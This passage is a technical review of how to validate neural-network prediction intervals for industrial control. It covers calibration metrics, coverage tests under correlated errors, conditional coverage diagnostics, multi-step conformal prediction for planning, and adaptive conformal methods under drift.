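- They multiplied every predicted mean by 0.9.
- They multiplied the means by factors from 0.9 to 1.1 and the standard deviations by factors from 1.1 to 0.9.

A measure passed if it worsened by at least 3%. CWC, ENCE and a related binned comparison of variances passed most consistently. CWC was the most stable over 100 repetitions of the last test. Wibbeke and colleagues still recommend ENCE for general use, because it covers many levels of uncertainty and, in their view, needs no settings.

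### Does the benchmark support its conclusion?

The 3% threshold favours measures that change sharply when intervals are miscalibrated. If errors are normal and every standard deviation is 10% too small, the expected interval score rises by 1.5% at the 90% level and by 2.2% at the 95% level, and CRPS rises by 0.3%. Both scores change in the right direction but fail the test because they rise by less than 3%. Coverage at the 90% level falls to 86%, which makes CWC about seven times as large with η = 50, and ENCE rises from near zero to about 11%. CWC and ENCE therefore detect this fault well, but a measure that changes sharply can still rank methods wrongly, as the hedging example shows.

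The test with the shrunken means has a more serious problem. Wibbeke and colleagues draw each prediction around the true value y:

ŷ = y + σε

where ε is standard normal noise. Multiplying the prediction by 0.9 changes the error from σε to −0.1y + 0.9σε, so the mean squared error changes as follows:

before: E[σ²]

after: 0.01 E[y²] + 0.81 E[σ²]

The "spoiled" predictions are therefore better whenever E[y²] is less than 19 E[σ²]. If σ is 1 and the root-mean-square value of y is 2, the mean squared error falls from 1 to 0.85. Wibbeke and colleagues count it as a mistake when the interval score and CRPS improve here, but the predictions may really be better. The stated variance of 1 is now too large, so ENCE can correctly indicate worse calibration even though the error is smaller.

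Shrinking helps because the simulation scatters predictions around the truth. The most extreme predictions are then usually too extreme, and pulling them towards the average reduces the error. In a calibrated forecast, the truth scatters around the prediction instead, y = ŷ + σε, and multiplying ŷ by 0.9 raises the mean squared error from E[σ²] to E[σ²] + 0.01 E[ŷ²]. A benchmark that drew the truth around the predictions would be a fairer test of proper scores.

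The formula for σ adds another distortion. σ is the sum of 0.05R, where R is the range of the outputs, a sine term no larger than 1, and normal noise with standard deviation 0.05R. When R is in the hundreds or more, this sum is negative for about 15% of the readings and is replaced by a tiny positive constant. Almost any change to the mean then puts these readings far outside their intervals. PICP falls by about 14 percentage points, which with η = 50 multiplies CWC by several hundred or more. ENCE and the log-likelihood change just as sharply, because they divide by the predicted variance or its square root. This sensitivity probably explains part of their success in the tests that changed the means.

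The benchmark thus gives good evidence that measures conflict and weak evidence for preferring CWC. ENCE also has a setting after all, the number of bins. Pernot (2023), in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*, shows that for calibrated predictions ENCE grows with the square root of that number. Each bin's error differs from the predicted one by chance, and taking absolute values prevents these differences from cancelling. For normal errors, N readings and B bins,

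ENCE ≈ √( B / (πN) )

Even when predictions are perfectly calibrated, ENCE rises with more bins or fewer readings. With 5,000 readings, it is about 2.5% for 10 bins, 5% for 36 and 8% for 100. With 10 bins and only 164 readings, the size of the smallest data set in the benchmark, it is about 14%. That is more than the 11% that a 10% error in σ produces in a large sample. Wibbeke and colleagues found similar behaviour with 7, 10 and 15 bins, but they also advise having at least 500 to 1,000 readings.

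Pernot proposes calculating ENCE for several numbers of bins, B, plotting it against √B and extending the line back to √B = 0. For one set of predicted molecular energies, this lowered the estimated calibration error from about 5% to about 2%.

### Coverage when errors have heavy tails

When a measure uses squared errors, one large miss can also hide the fact that the intervals are too wide for the other readings. In the ten-reading record, the intervals 2.0 °C wide had an actual error of 0.76 °C, close to the predicted 0.61 °C, but this was mostly due to reading 9. Without that reading, the actual error is 0.25 °C and ENCE rises from 15% to 32%.

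*Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (Pernot, 2024) shows this problem in real data. Pernot compared two tests of average calibration on nine data sets from chemistry and materials science. One compares the mean squared error with the mean predicted variance, as ENCE does within each bin. The other divides each error by its predicted standard deviation and checks that the mean square of the results is 1. Both tests follow from the same definition of calibration, but they disagreed on five of the nine data sets. In simulations with the heaviest tails, a test designed to accept 95% of calibrated data sets accepted only about 65%.

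PICP is less sensitive to extreme errors, because it counts an error of ten standard deviations as one miss, the same as an error of three. *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty* (Pernot, 2024) bases a simple test on this. The ratios of error to predicted standard deviation often follow Student's t distribution, whose tails get heavier as the degrees of freedom, ν, decrease. For ν above 3, the interval μ ± 1.96σ contains 95% of outcomes to within about half a percentage point, so an engineer can test the intervals by counting the outcomes that fall inside them, without knowing ν.

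This shortcut works only at the 95% level. With ν = 4 and the correct σ, Gaussian intervals cover 91.9% at the nominal 90% level, 95.0% at the 95% level and 97.8% at the 99% level. An engineer who tested σ at 99% would wrongly conclude that it was too small.

Pernot applied the test to 33 data sets of material properties. Ten had tails too heavy for a reliable result, 18 passed, and five failed, all five with coverage slightly above 95%. The mean-square test could be applied to only 17 of the data sets, and the two tests agreed on 13 of those.

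Counting hits is even more useful for networks that output bounds directly, since no standard deviation has to be converted into an interval. However, PICP cannot exceed 1. *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists* (2022) points out that once every observation lies inside its interval, PICP no longer shows how much too wide the intervals are. The interval score still does, because it keeps rising with the width. It is less robust than PICP, though, since it penalizes each miss in proportion to its distance from the interval. One faulty reading 10 °C outside a 90% interval adds 200 °C to the total, or 0.2 °C to the mean over 1,000 readings. An engineer should therefore check the largest misses for sensor faults before using the interval score to rank methods with similar coverage.

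## What an observed coverage rate can prove

PICP is robust to extreme errors, but a second record from the same plant would give a different value by chance.

### Sampling error

If readings fall inside their intervals independently, each with probability c, the standard error of PICP over N readings is

√( c(1 − c) / N )

For 500 readings and 90% true coverage, the standard error of the observed coverage rate (PICP) is √(0.09/500) = 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points. About 95% of such records would give a PICP between 87.4% and 92.6%.

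Plant readings are rarely independent, though. If the model's temperature is too low at one instant, it will probably be too low at the next, so misses come in bursts. *Designing a Satellite Serviced Quantum Network Backbone for Concurrent Global Connectivity* (2026), which has to average correlated simulation output, gives the usual correction. It converts N correlated readings into the number of independent ones that would give an equally precise average:

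N(eff) = N / ( 1 + 2 Σ ρ(j) ), summed over j = 1, 2, 3, …

Here ρ(j) is the correlation between readings j steps apart, with a hit counted as 1 and a miss as 0. Suppose this correlation is 0.9 from one step to the next and decays geometrically. The sum is then 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, so 500 readings are equivalent to 500/19, or about 26, independent ones. The standard error rises to 5.8 points, and a PICP of 80% would not be very surprising. With this correlation, a miss follows a miss 91% of the time, so an average burst lasts 11 readings. The record contains only four or five bursts, and one burst more or fewer changes PICP by about two points.

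The standard error of the coverage rate depends on the correlation between hits, which can be much weaker than the correlation between errors. If normally distributed errors have a correlation of 0.9 from one step to the next, the hits of a 90% interval have a correlation of only about 0.6. The 500 readings then carry as much information about coverage as about 74 independent readings, and the standard error is 3.5 percentage points. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) shows a similar effect in data grouped by document. The same 1,000 rows carried as much information as 217 independent rows about the median and 621 about the 95th percentile.

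Allowing for dependence between readings can change whether an observed coverage rate is evidence of miscalibration. In a study of electricity demand, *Conformal Coverage of Time Series* (2026) reports an observed coverage of 91.2% for 90% intervals. That is outside the range that would contain 95% of results if the data were exchangeable. A range calculated from blocks of neighbouring readings is wider and includes 91.2%, so the result is not good evidence that the intervals are too wide.

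### Testing the number of misses

Banks have long had to judge such counts. A bank's value-at-risk is the loss that its trading portfolio should exceed on only a stated share of days, such as 1%, which makes it a one-sided prediction bound. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, introduced a test of whether the number of misses fits the stated rate. With X misses in N readings and an observed miss rate m = X/N, the statistic is

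K = 2 [ X ln( m / (1 − c) ) + (N − X) ln( (1 − m) / c ) ]

K is zero when the observed and stated rates are equal, and grows as they move apart. If the stated rate is correct and the misses are independent, K exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of records. For 500 readings with 90% intervals, 60 misses give K = 2.1, which is below this threshold, and 65 misses give K = 4.6, which is above it. If the hits have the correlation of 0.9 described above, dividing K by 19 corrects for it, and 65 misses then give only 0.24.

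Passing the test is weak evidence that intervals have the right coverage, because intervals that really cover 87% would fail it in only about 58% of records of 500 independent readings. *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) cites a similar result from Kupiec for a bank whose 1% bound is really exceeded 3% of the time. One year of daily data is enough to detect the error about 65% of the time, and two years about 90%.

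Regulators have nevertheless based decisions on short records. *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates* (Lopez, 1998) describes the rules that took effect for large US trading banks that year. Up to four misses of a 1% bound in 250 trading days were acceptable, five to nine raised the bank's capital requirement, and ten or more marked its model as inaccurate. If misses are independent, an accurate model has about an 11% chance of five or more misses in 250 days, and a model with a true miss rate of 3% has about a 13% chance of four or fewer.

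### Testing for bursts

Kupiec's test ignores the order of the misses. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, proposed a framework that also checks whether one miss makes another more likely. Take 100 readings with 90% intervals and ten misses, which come in five separate pairs. PICP is exactly 0.90 and K is zero. Counting what follows each reading except the last gives

| Current reading | Next is a hit | Next is a miss | Miss rate |
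|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 84 | 5 | 5.6% |
| Miss | 5 | 5 | 50% |

The test compares how well two explanations fit these counts. With separate miss rates after hits and after misses, the log-likelihood is

84 ln 0.944 + 5 ln 0.056 + 5 ln 0.5 + 5 ln 0.5 = −26.2

With a single miss rate of 10/99, it is

89 ln 0.899 + 10 ln 0.101 = −32.4

Twice the difference is 12.4, far above the threshold of 3.84, so these misses are very unlikely to be independent. After a miss, the next interval should have been wider or shifted. Adding K to this statistic gives a joint test of the miss rate and the bursts, with a threshold of 5.99.

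The joint test also often fails to reject incorrect bounds. Lopez simulated returns whose variance changed over time and tested bounds that assumed a constant variance equal to the true average. Kupiec's test rejected these bounds in 21% of simulations and the joint test in 25%. When the bounds instead used a moving average to estimate the variance, the joint test rejected them in only 7% to 12% of simulations, compared with 5% for correct bounds. Campbell adds that a test for bursts of misses detects only the pattern it was designed to detect. If a miss makes another more likely a week later but not the next day, Christoffersen's test will not detect it.

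Clustered misses do not always mean that the intervals are poorly calibrated. In simulation mode, errors carry over from step to step, so misses will cluster even when the intervals have the right coverage at every instant. In that case, the clustering mainly reduces the effective number of independent readings in the record.

### The luck of the training data

A large test record cannot remove the variation that comes from training. Sluijterman and colleagues fitted a straight line to 25 noisy points from a linear function and calculated the textbook 80% prediction interval, which is exactly correct for this problem. They repeated the procedure 500 times with new data, and the PICP, measured on 500 test points each time, ranged from 0.58 to 0.92.

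With 500 independent test points, sampling error alone gives the observed coverage a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. The most extreme of 500 results would typically be five or six points from 80%, so most of the spread must come from the 25 training points. If those training points happen to lie close to the line, for example, the noise estimate is too low and the intervals are too narrow.

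A single data set can test the coverage of one trained network. If the network's PICP on 500 independent readings is 0.58, it probably covers about 58% of new readings under the same conditions, even if the method that produced it is correct on average. An engineer approving a network therefore needs to test the exact network that will run the plant. Sluijterman and colleagues conclude that nobody can test coverage on a single data set, which is true for a method because its stated coverage is an average over possible training sets. Ranking methods therefore takes several training runs (interval neural networks also vary from run to run).

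### Testing on a simulated system

To test a method properly, Sluijterman and colleagues propose simulating the data:

1. Choose a true function f(x), a noise distribution and a fixed set of test inputs.
2. Simulate a training set, train the network and calculate its interval at every test input. Repeat this 100 times with new training data.
3. At each test input, calculate the probability that a new observation falls inside each of the 100 intervals, and average the results. With normal noise of standard deviation σ(x), the probability for one interval is Φ((U − f)/σ) − Φ((L − f)/σ). The average is the coverage fraction at x.
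4. Average the squared difference between this fraction and c over all the test inputs.

PICP averages over inputs for one trained network, so high coverage at some inputs can hide low coverage at others. The coverage fraction avoids this problem because it is computed separately at each input, by averaging over trained networks.

In one of their experiments, the noise grew with the distance of x from zero. A bootstrap method assumed constant noise, while a version of dropout estimated the noise at each input. Averaged over 100 simulations, the bootstrap's PICP was slightly closer to the nominal 90%. But the mean squared difference between coverage at each input and 90% was 0.011 for the bootstrap and 0.0011 for dropout. This means coverage at a typical input was off by about 10 points for the bootstrap and 3 points for dropout, so an engineer who went by PICP would have chosen the worse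 method.

The procedure requires knowledge of the true system, which Wibbeke and colleagues object severely limits its use in real-world settings. Sluijterman and colleagues suggest fitting one model to a real data set and treating it as the truth, with a second model for the noise variance. When they did this with Boston house prices, PICP was close to the nominal 80% in most simulations, but the intervals were too wide or too narrow at almost every input.

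An engineer with a good physical simulator of the plant could use it in the same way. The result would apply to the real plant only to the extent that the simulator matches it. If the simulator leaves out a sticking valve, the test will not show how the intervals behave when the valve sticks. With a very large real data set, the engineer can avoid this problem by dividing the data into 100 training sets and a test set, but few plants have enough data.

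### Is average coverage enough for safety?

The answer depends on what the misses cost. In the earlier heat exchanger example, the plant spends half its time at low flow and half at high flow. Suppose a miss costs 1 unit at low flow and 10 at high flow. Intervals that cover 90% in both regimes have an expected cost per reading of

0.5 × 0.10 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.10 × 10 = 0.55

Intervals that cover 99% at low flow and 81% at high flow have the same average coverage, but their expected cost is

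0.5 × 0.01 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.19 × 10 = 0.955

Average coverage is enough if a miss does about the same harm everywhere and the plant operates under the same mix of conditions as in the test record. Otherwise, the engineer needs to know the coverage in each regime, and ideally at every operating condition.

When inputs vary continuously, a method that guarantees coverage at every operating condition for every possible distribution must give intervals of infinite average width at almost every condition. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) credit this result to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman. It holds because a record almost never contains exactly the operating condition that comes next. Unless the engineer assumes otherwise, no finite record can rule out that the plant behaves quite differently at a flow of exactly 3.217 litres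 per minute.

Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker target, which is 90% coverage in every group of conditions that makes up at least a tenth of operation. There is a simple way to reach it. If 99% intervals miss 1% of all readings, then even if every miss fell in one such group, the miss rate there would be at most

0.01 / 0.10 = 10%

With normal errors, 99% intervals are 57% wider than 90% intervals. For groups that make up as little as 1% of operation, the engineer would need 99.9% intervals, which are twice as wide as 90% intervals. Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can do essentially better on average width than this crude solution.

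This limits what can be guaranteed, but a particular network may still have good pointwise coverage. If the distribution of outputs changes smoothly with the inputs, some methods approach pointwise coverage as data accumulate. An engineer usually has good reason to expect similar temperatures at 3.00 and 3.01 litres per minute, unless a valve switches between those flow rates. Barber and colleagues also show that coverage can be guaranteed for a restricted family of groups, such as all conditions within some distance of a given one. More complex families require wider intervals.

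### Looking for weak regions

Even without a guarantee, the engineer can check coverage separately in the regions that matter. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), an audit of models that predict the course of Alzheimer's disease, shows why the choice of regions is important. It examined 68 combinations of patient group, model and nominal level. Average coverage was at its nominal level throughout, but high-risk patients had too little coverage in 57 combinations. Groups defined by severity of illness fell short by an average of 6.1 points, while groups defined by sex, age, education or race showed no shortfall on average. An engineer who divided a plant's record only by day of the week could similarly miss low coverage at high load.

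Sampling error is larger in small groups. If 500 independent readings are split equally among ten regions, each region has 50, and the standard error of its coverage rate is 4.2 percentage points. Even if true coverage is exactly 90% in every region, the lowest observed rate among the ten would average about 83%. A region singled out for low coverage therefore needs a second test on new data.

*SPACE* (2026) measures coverage of time-ordered records in a sliding window and reports how far it strays from the nominal level, which can reveal an hour of poor coverage that a weekly average would hide. *CREDO* (2026) calculates coverage on outlying inputs alone, because intervals are least reliable where training data are sparse. An engineer can also check coverage by interval width. QUMPHY's *Report on developing methods on uncertainty quantification* (2026), from a European measurement project,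 combines checks of this kind to compare eight methods for estimating uncertainty in medical predictions. These checks gave practical information about the models that measures over the whole test set did not.

Sorting by width fails if all the intervals are equally wide, and fixed regions may not match the places where coverage is poor. Worst-slab coverage searches for those places. A slab is the set of inputs for which a weighted sum of the input variables lies between two limits, such as all conditions with a flow between 3 and 4 litres per minute. The search tries many slabs that each contain at least a set share of the data and reports the lowest coverage. Taking the minimum favours slabs whose measured coverage is low by chance. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) therefore distinguishes a biased version, which uses the same data for searching and scoring, from an unbiased one,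 which uses separate data for each. *TabReliBench* (2026) uses half the test data to find the worst slab and the other half to measure its coverage.

### Predicting the misses

Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, train a separate classifier to predict from the inputs whether a reading will fall inside its prediction interval. If coverage is c at every operating condition, no classifier can do better than always predicting the probability c. A classifier that does better on new readings shows that some conditions have the wrong coverage.

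Let h(x) be the classifier's predicted coverage at x, and let Z be 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. The score they recommend, L1-ERT, is the average over the test readings of

Z − c where h(x) > c, and c − Z where h(x) < c

For the heat exchanger with 99% coverage at low flow and 81% at high flow, a good classifier predicts more than 90% at low flow and less at high flow. The average gain is 0.99 − 0.90 = 0.09 at low flow and 0.90 − 0.81 = 0.09 at high flow, so L1-ERT is 0.09, the average distance between pointwise and nominal coverage. To reach this score, the classifier only has to predict correctly whether coverage is above or below 90%. Errors in that prediction lower the score, so a poor classifier tends to understate the distance. To avoid overfitting, Braun and colleagues divide the test data into five parts and score each part with a classifier trained on the other four.

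They compared this check with older ones on simulated data with eight inputs, only one of which affected the noise. One set of 90% intervals had constant width, and its pointwise coverage was off by 9.8 points on average. The other was ideal. With 1,500 test points, the checks gave

| Check | Constant-width intervals | Ideal intervals | Correct in both cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1-ERT | 0.091 | −0.005 | yes |
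| Average coverage gap across clusters of similar inputs | 0.016 | 0.014 | no |
| Worst-slab coverage | 74% | 79% | no |
| Correlation between width and hits | 0.000 | 0.019 | no |

The ideal intervals would have failed the worst-slab coverage check, while the constant-width intervals would have passed the other two older checks. Even with 5,000 points, the cluster-based check barely distinguished the two sets of intervals. On eight real data sets, a fast classifier based on decision trees detected about twice as much miscoverage as the cluster-based check.

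L1-ERT is the most convincing of these recent diagnostics, but Braun and colleagues assume independent test data. In a plant record, neighbouring readings have similar inputs and often belong to the same burst of misses. If the engineer splits the readings at random, the classifier can train on some readings from a burst and then predict the misses in the rest, so a burst that occurred by chance looks like a region of inputs with poor coverage. Keeping whole stretches of the record together in the split reduces this risk.

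The classifier can also help correct poor coverage. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a similar audit model to estimate where the original model is reliable, forms groups from those estimates, and sets the coverage within each group. The method is for predicted categories, but the same grouping can be applied to intervals. Separate calibration works well when the groups are already known. In simulations for the software package *pintervals* (2026), all the methods had about the right coverage overall, but those that accounted for groups came much closer to the nominal level within each group.

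### How many trials a safety target needs

Safety targets are often far stricter than a 10% miss rate. If a bound may fail in at most 1 of 1,000 cases, a 90% interval can't meet that target even if it is perfectly calibrated, so the engineer has to construct and test a 99.9% bound. Split conformal prediction would need prediction errors from at least 999 calibration cases to set that bound.

The best possible test result is no misses at all. If the real miss rate is p, the probability of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on the miss rate:

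(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

With 500 trials and no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is 0.6%, six times the target of 1 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below the target takes about 3,000 trials with no misses, about 4,700 with one miss, or about 6,300 with two.

Kupiec's test checks whether the observed number of misses is compatible with a claimed coverage rate c. When N readings contain no misses, the test statistic K is −2N ln c, according to the documentation for MathWorks' risk software. For a 99.9% bound and 500 readings, K is 1.0, so the bound passes. This shows only that the record is compatible with a miss rate of 0.1%. It is also compatible with a miss rate of 0.3%, for which K is 3.0.

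The 3,000 trials must be independent and resemble the conditions of use. If misses were as clustered as in the example with 26 effective readings, the engineer would need roughly 57,000 readings, or 16 hours at one per second. Sixteen hours at low flow would still provide no evidence about coverage at high flow. To show the same limit in each of ten operating regimes, the engineer needs 3,000 independent trials per regime, all without a miss.

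## Coverage under time dependence, feedback and changed conditions

A prediction interval that passed every test on recorded data can still miss the true value too often in use. Successive errors may be dependent, so misses cluster within a single run. A controller that acts on the interval may steer the plant into states where coverage is poor. The plant may also drift or enter conditions missing from the training data.

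### Each step or the whole trajectory

A controller that plans 20 steps ahead needs all 20 outputs to stay inside their intervals, because a single miss may be enough to cross a limit. If each interval covers 95% and misses are independent, the probability that all 20 hold is

0.95²⁰ = 0.36

Dependence between steps can raise or lower the probability that all 20 outcomes fall inside their 95% intervals. If a single cause makes all the steps hit or miss together, that probability is 95%. If every run has exactly one miss, equally likely to fall at any step, each step still has 95% coverage, but no run stays inside its intervals throughout. Coverage at each step is therefore a poor guide to coverage of the whole trajectory.

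The simplest correction splits the permitted miss rate over the steps. By Boole's inequality, the chance of at least one miss is never more than the sum of the chances at the separate steps, however the errors depend on one another:

P(any miss in T steps) ≤ T × (miss rate per step)

For 95% coverage of all 20 steps together, each step may miss 0.05/20 = 0.25% of the time, so the engineer needs 99.75% intervals. With normal errors, these are 54% wider than 95% intervals. Split conformal prediction, which takes the width from ranked errors on held-out data, needs at least 399 calibration runs for a 99.75% interval, compared with 19 for a 95% interval.

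*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) applies this correction to robots and cars that must avoid pedestrians. Each recorded trajectory counts as one calibration case, so errors within a trajectory may depend on each other in any way, as long as the trajectories are independent. An LSTM predicts where the pedestrians will walk, and the ranked errors at each step give a radius around the predicted position. If the car must stay 0.5 m from a pedestrian and the radius is 0.8 m, the planner keeps it at least 1.3 m from the predicted position, so a pedestrian within 0.8 m of that position is at least 0.5 m from the car.

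In a simulation with three pedestrians, 20 steps and 2,000 calibration trajectories, the allowed 5% miss rate was split evenly across the steps, so the radius at each step was the fifth-largest calibration error. Of 500 test trajectories, 498 stayed inside all their regions, compared with the 475 needed to meet the 95% target. The split allows for the worst case, in which misses at different steps all fall on different trajectories, but here the same trajectories probably missed at several steps.

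The planner can recover some of the lost space by replanning at every step. Lindemann and colleagues prove that only the one-step regions then need to hold, provided the planner can find a permitted plan each time. Replanning lowered the quantity the planner minimizes, a measure of speed and distance travelled, from an average of 414 to 367.

Their second test, in a driving simulator, used a version of the method that the proof doesn't cover. The car drove for 60 steps, but they split the allowed miss rate over only 30 because they had too little calibration data. They also used the smallest radius found at any time for each prediction distance, and let the planner relax the safety constraint for a penalty. Only one of 100 runs broke the distance rule.

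Splitting is unnecessary if each trajectory gets a single score. In *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023) multiply the error at each step by a weight and use the largest result as the score. They optimise the weights on additional data so that steps with typically large errors don't dominate, and test the method on pedestrian trajectories and the altitude of an F-16 fighter jet.

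The earlier example of a wrong constant that accumulates over three steps shows the gain. The temperature errors there have standard deviations of 0.10, 0.19 and 0.27 °C and are fully dependent. If they are normal, 95% coverage of all three steps takes these half-widths:

| Method | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate split over the steps | 0.24 °C | 0.45 °C | 0.65 °C |
| Largest error, no weights | 0.53 °C | 0.53 °C | 0.53 °C |
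| Largest error, ideal weights | 0.20 °C | 0.37 °C | 0.53 °C |

The same idea applies to verification, where an engineer wants to show that a system meets a requirement throughout a run. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) recommends conformal prediction for this because it needs no assumptions about the learned model. For the heat exchanger, the engineer could record the highest outlet temperature in each of 99 independent one-hour runs. The outlet temperature in the next run then stays at or below the 95th smallest of these maxima with probability at least 95%, even if the readings within a run depend on one another.

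### Calibrating for steady operation

Many plants provide one long record instead of hundreds of separate runs. In *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction*, Bakhtiaridoust, Baumann and Deka (2026) match the calibration data to the distribution of states the system visits over the long term.

The long-run mix of states is called the invariant measure because the dynamics leave it unchanged. Suppose the heat exchanger switches from low to high flow with probability 0.1 at each step, and back with probability 0.3. In the long run it spends 75% of its time at low flow. If it starts with a 75% chance of low flow, the chance one step later is still 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. An error at any later step therefore has the same distribution as a calibration error drawn from this mix, and the conformal proof applies at every step.

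The guarantee requires that an invariant measure exists, that the system starts in it, and that the calibration states are independent draws from it. Consecutive readings don't satisfy the last condition, so an engineer would have to take readings far enough apart to be nearly independent. Bakhtiaridoust and colleagues compared four ways of collecting calibration data for a simulated rotating system, with a nominal one-step coverage of 97.5%:

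| Calibration states | Average coverage | Standard deviation between repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, from the invariant measure | 97.5% | 0.2 points |
| Independent, from other states | 95.4% | 0.2 points |
| Consecutive, in steady operation | 92.5% | 7.1 points |
| Consecutive, from a start-up phase | 81.5% | 13.7 points |

Both conditions matter, and a short stretch of consecutive readings did more harm here than a wrong mix of states.

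The test also shows that average coverage may be a poor indicator of safety. The system receives a jolt of size 3.0 whenever the rotation passes through a narrow sector, which happens in 2.2% of steps. The linear predictor can't represent these jolts properly, and the average radius of the calibrated region was only 0.125. Because the permitted miss rate is 2.5%, the region can miss nearly every jolt and still reach its coverage target.

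For several steps ahead, Bakhtiaridoust and colleagues assume that the predictor enlarges any difference between two states by a factor of at most L per step. If q is the one-step radius, the radius at step j is

q (1 + L + L² + … + L^(j−1))

With L = 1.1, the first three radii are q, 2.1q and 3.31q. By Boole's inequality, the errors at all five steps of a prediction stay within their radii with a probability of at least 1 − 5 × 0.025, or 87.5%. In the simulation, 89.1% of runs stayed within these radii, which averaged 0.39. Calibrating on the largest unweighted error covered 97.5% of runs, with a radius of 3.01.

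Bakhtiaridoust and colleagues present the smaller radius as an advantage, but the two methods had different targets. About 11% of five-step runs contain a jolt, almost exactly the share that their regions missed, so most of the reduction in width probably comes from leaving out the jolts.

### When a controller acts on the interval

An invariant measure is specific to one controller. Bakhtiaridoust and colleagues point out that a new feedback policy can change which states the system visits and so invalidate the calibration. Lindemann and colleagues avoid the same problem by assuming that the car's movements do not change how the pedestrians walk. They consider this assumption roughly true when a car drives cautiously, but not when a robot comes too close to someone. As a partial remedy, they suggest wider prediction regions that remain valid for every distribution within a set distance of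 the calibration data's distribution.

In a plant, prediction intervals can change the operating conditions. If the heat exchanger's intervals are too narrow at high flow, a controller that uses them may overestimate the margin below the temperature limit and run at high flow more often. This lowers average coverage, as in the earlier example of the two flow regimes.

A controller that optimises can do more damage by selecting the network's mistakes. Suppose it compares ten possible actions that would all lead to the same true temperature. For each action the network gives an upper bound that holds with 95% probability, and its errors are independent. The controller picks the action with the lowest bound, which is the one whose temperature the network underestimates most. The true temperature exceeds that bound whenever at least one of the ten bounds is too low:

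1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

So the bound for the chosen action fails 40% of the time, although each bound on its own fails 5% of the time. The effect is weaker in practice because real candidate actions have different outcomes and their prediction errors partly overlap. A test on randomly chosen actions would not reveal it.

The engineer can collect calibration runs with the controller switched on. But the new intervals change the controller's actions, so the engineer has to test again after each recalibration, and this process may not converge.

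### Following a drift

Suppose scale builds up in the heat exchanger's tubes and lowers the outlet temperature by 0.1 °C a week. After five weeks the predictions are 0.5 °C too high. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the coverage of a 90% interval has fallen to 74%.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the width after every reading. Let a(k) be the miss rate for which the method sets the interval at step k, and let e(k) be 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. The update is

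a(k + 1) = a(k) + γ (1 − c − e(k))

A miss lowers a(k), which widens the next interval, and a hit raises a(k) slightly. Gibbs and Candès set the step size γ to 0.005. The next table uses γ = 0.05 to make the changes visible. Its nominal coverage is 90%, and its half-widths are based on normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C.

| Step | a(k) | Half-width | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.82 °C | hit |
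| 2 | 0.105 | 0.81 °C | miss |
| 3 | 0.060 | 0.94 °C | miss |
| 4 | 0.015 | 1.22 °C | hit |
| 5 | 0.020 | 1.16 °C | miss |
| 6 | −0.025 | infinite | hit |

Below zero, the method gives an infinite interval, which can't miss, so a(k) rises again. Here the intervals stay infinite for six steps.

This mechanism also provides the guarantee. Because a(k) can never fall below −γ or rise above 1 + γ, hits and misses must balance in the long run. Adding up the updates over N steps gives

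| observed miss rate − (1 − c) | ≤ ( max(a(1), 1 − a(1)) + γ ) / (γN)

With a(1) = 0.10 and γ = 0.005, the right-hand side is 181/N. The observed miss rate is therefore within 18.1 percentage points of the target after 1,000 readings and within one point after 18,100 readings (about five hours at one reading per second). A larger γ tightens this bound but makes the interval widths less stable.

The result holds for any sequence of readings, including those affected by time dependence, drift or a controller that reacts to the intervals. It applies this broadly because the guarantee is weaker. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than the usual one because it concerns only average coverage over the stream of data. At a 90% target, a method that gave infinite intervals 90% of the time and empty ones otherwise would also satisfy it.

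Long runs of misses are also possible. If a(k) starts at 0.10 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers a(k) by only 0.0045, so 23 readings in a row can fall outside the interval before it becomes infinite. The run can be longer if a long calm period has raised a(k). For a plant near its limit, 23 seconds of misses may be too many, and an infinite interval leaves a controller with no permitted action.

In practice the method often behaves better than this worst case. Gibbs and Candès predicted the volatility of 12 stocks and measured coverage in windows of 500 trading days. Adaptive intervals performed well for all 12, but with a fixed miss rate, coverage deviated far from 90% for at least four, including Fannie Mae, a mortgage company, in the 2008 financial crisis. Robotics researchers have since used adaptive regions for planning. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal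 Prediction* (2024), for instance, uses them to restrict a robot's actions among moving agents.

Another way to follow a drift is to give recent errors more weight. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot whose dynamics change during operation, such as a small drone in wind. A network learns the residual dynamics, the part of the motion that the standard equations leave out. Weighted conformal prediction then bounds the network's error, with each calibration error counting for less as it ages. If the weight falls by 1% per reading, an error from 100 readings ago counts 37% as much as a new one. The controller, a control barrier function, allows only actions that keep the robot clear of obstacles for every residual within the bound.

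Weighting reduces the effect of drift but does not remove it. In the general theory, coverage can still fall below the target by an amount that depends on how much the older data differ from current data. In simulations by Pan and colleagues with a target of 60%, the version that learned during operation achieved coverage of between 57% and 67%. They chose this low target because wider bounds made the controller too cautious at the start.

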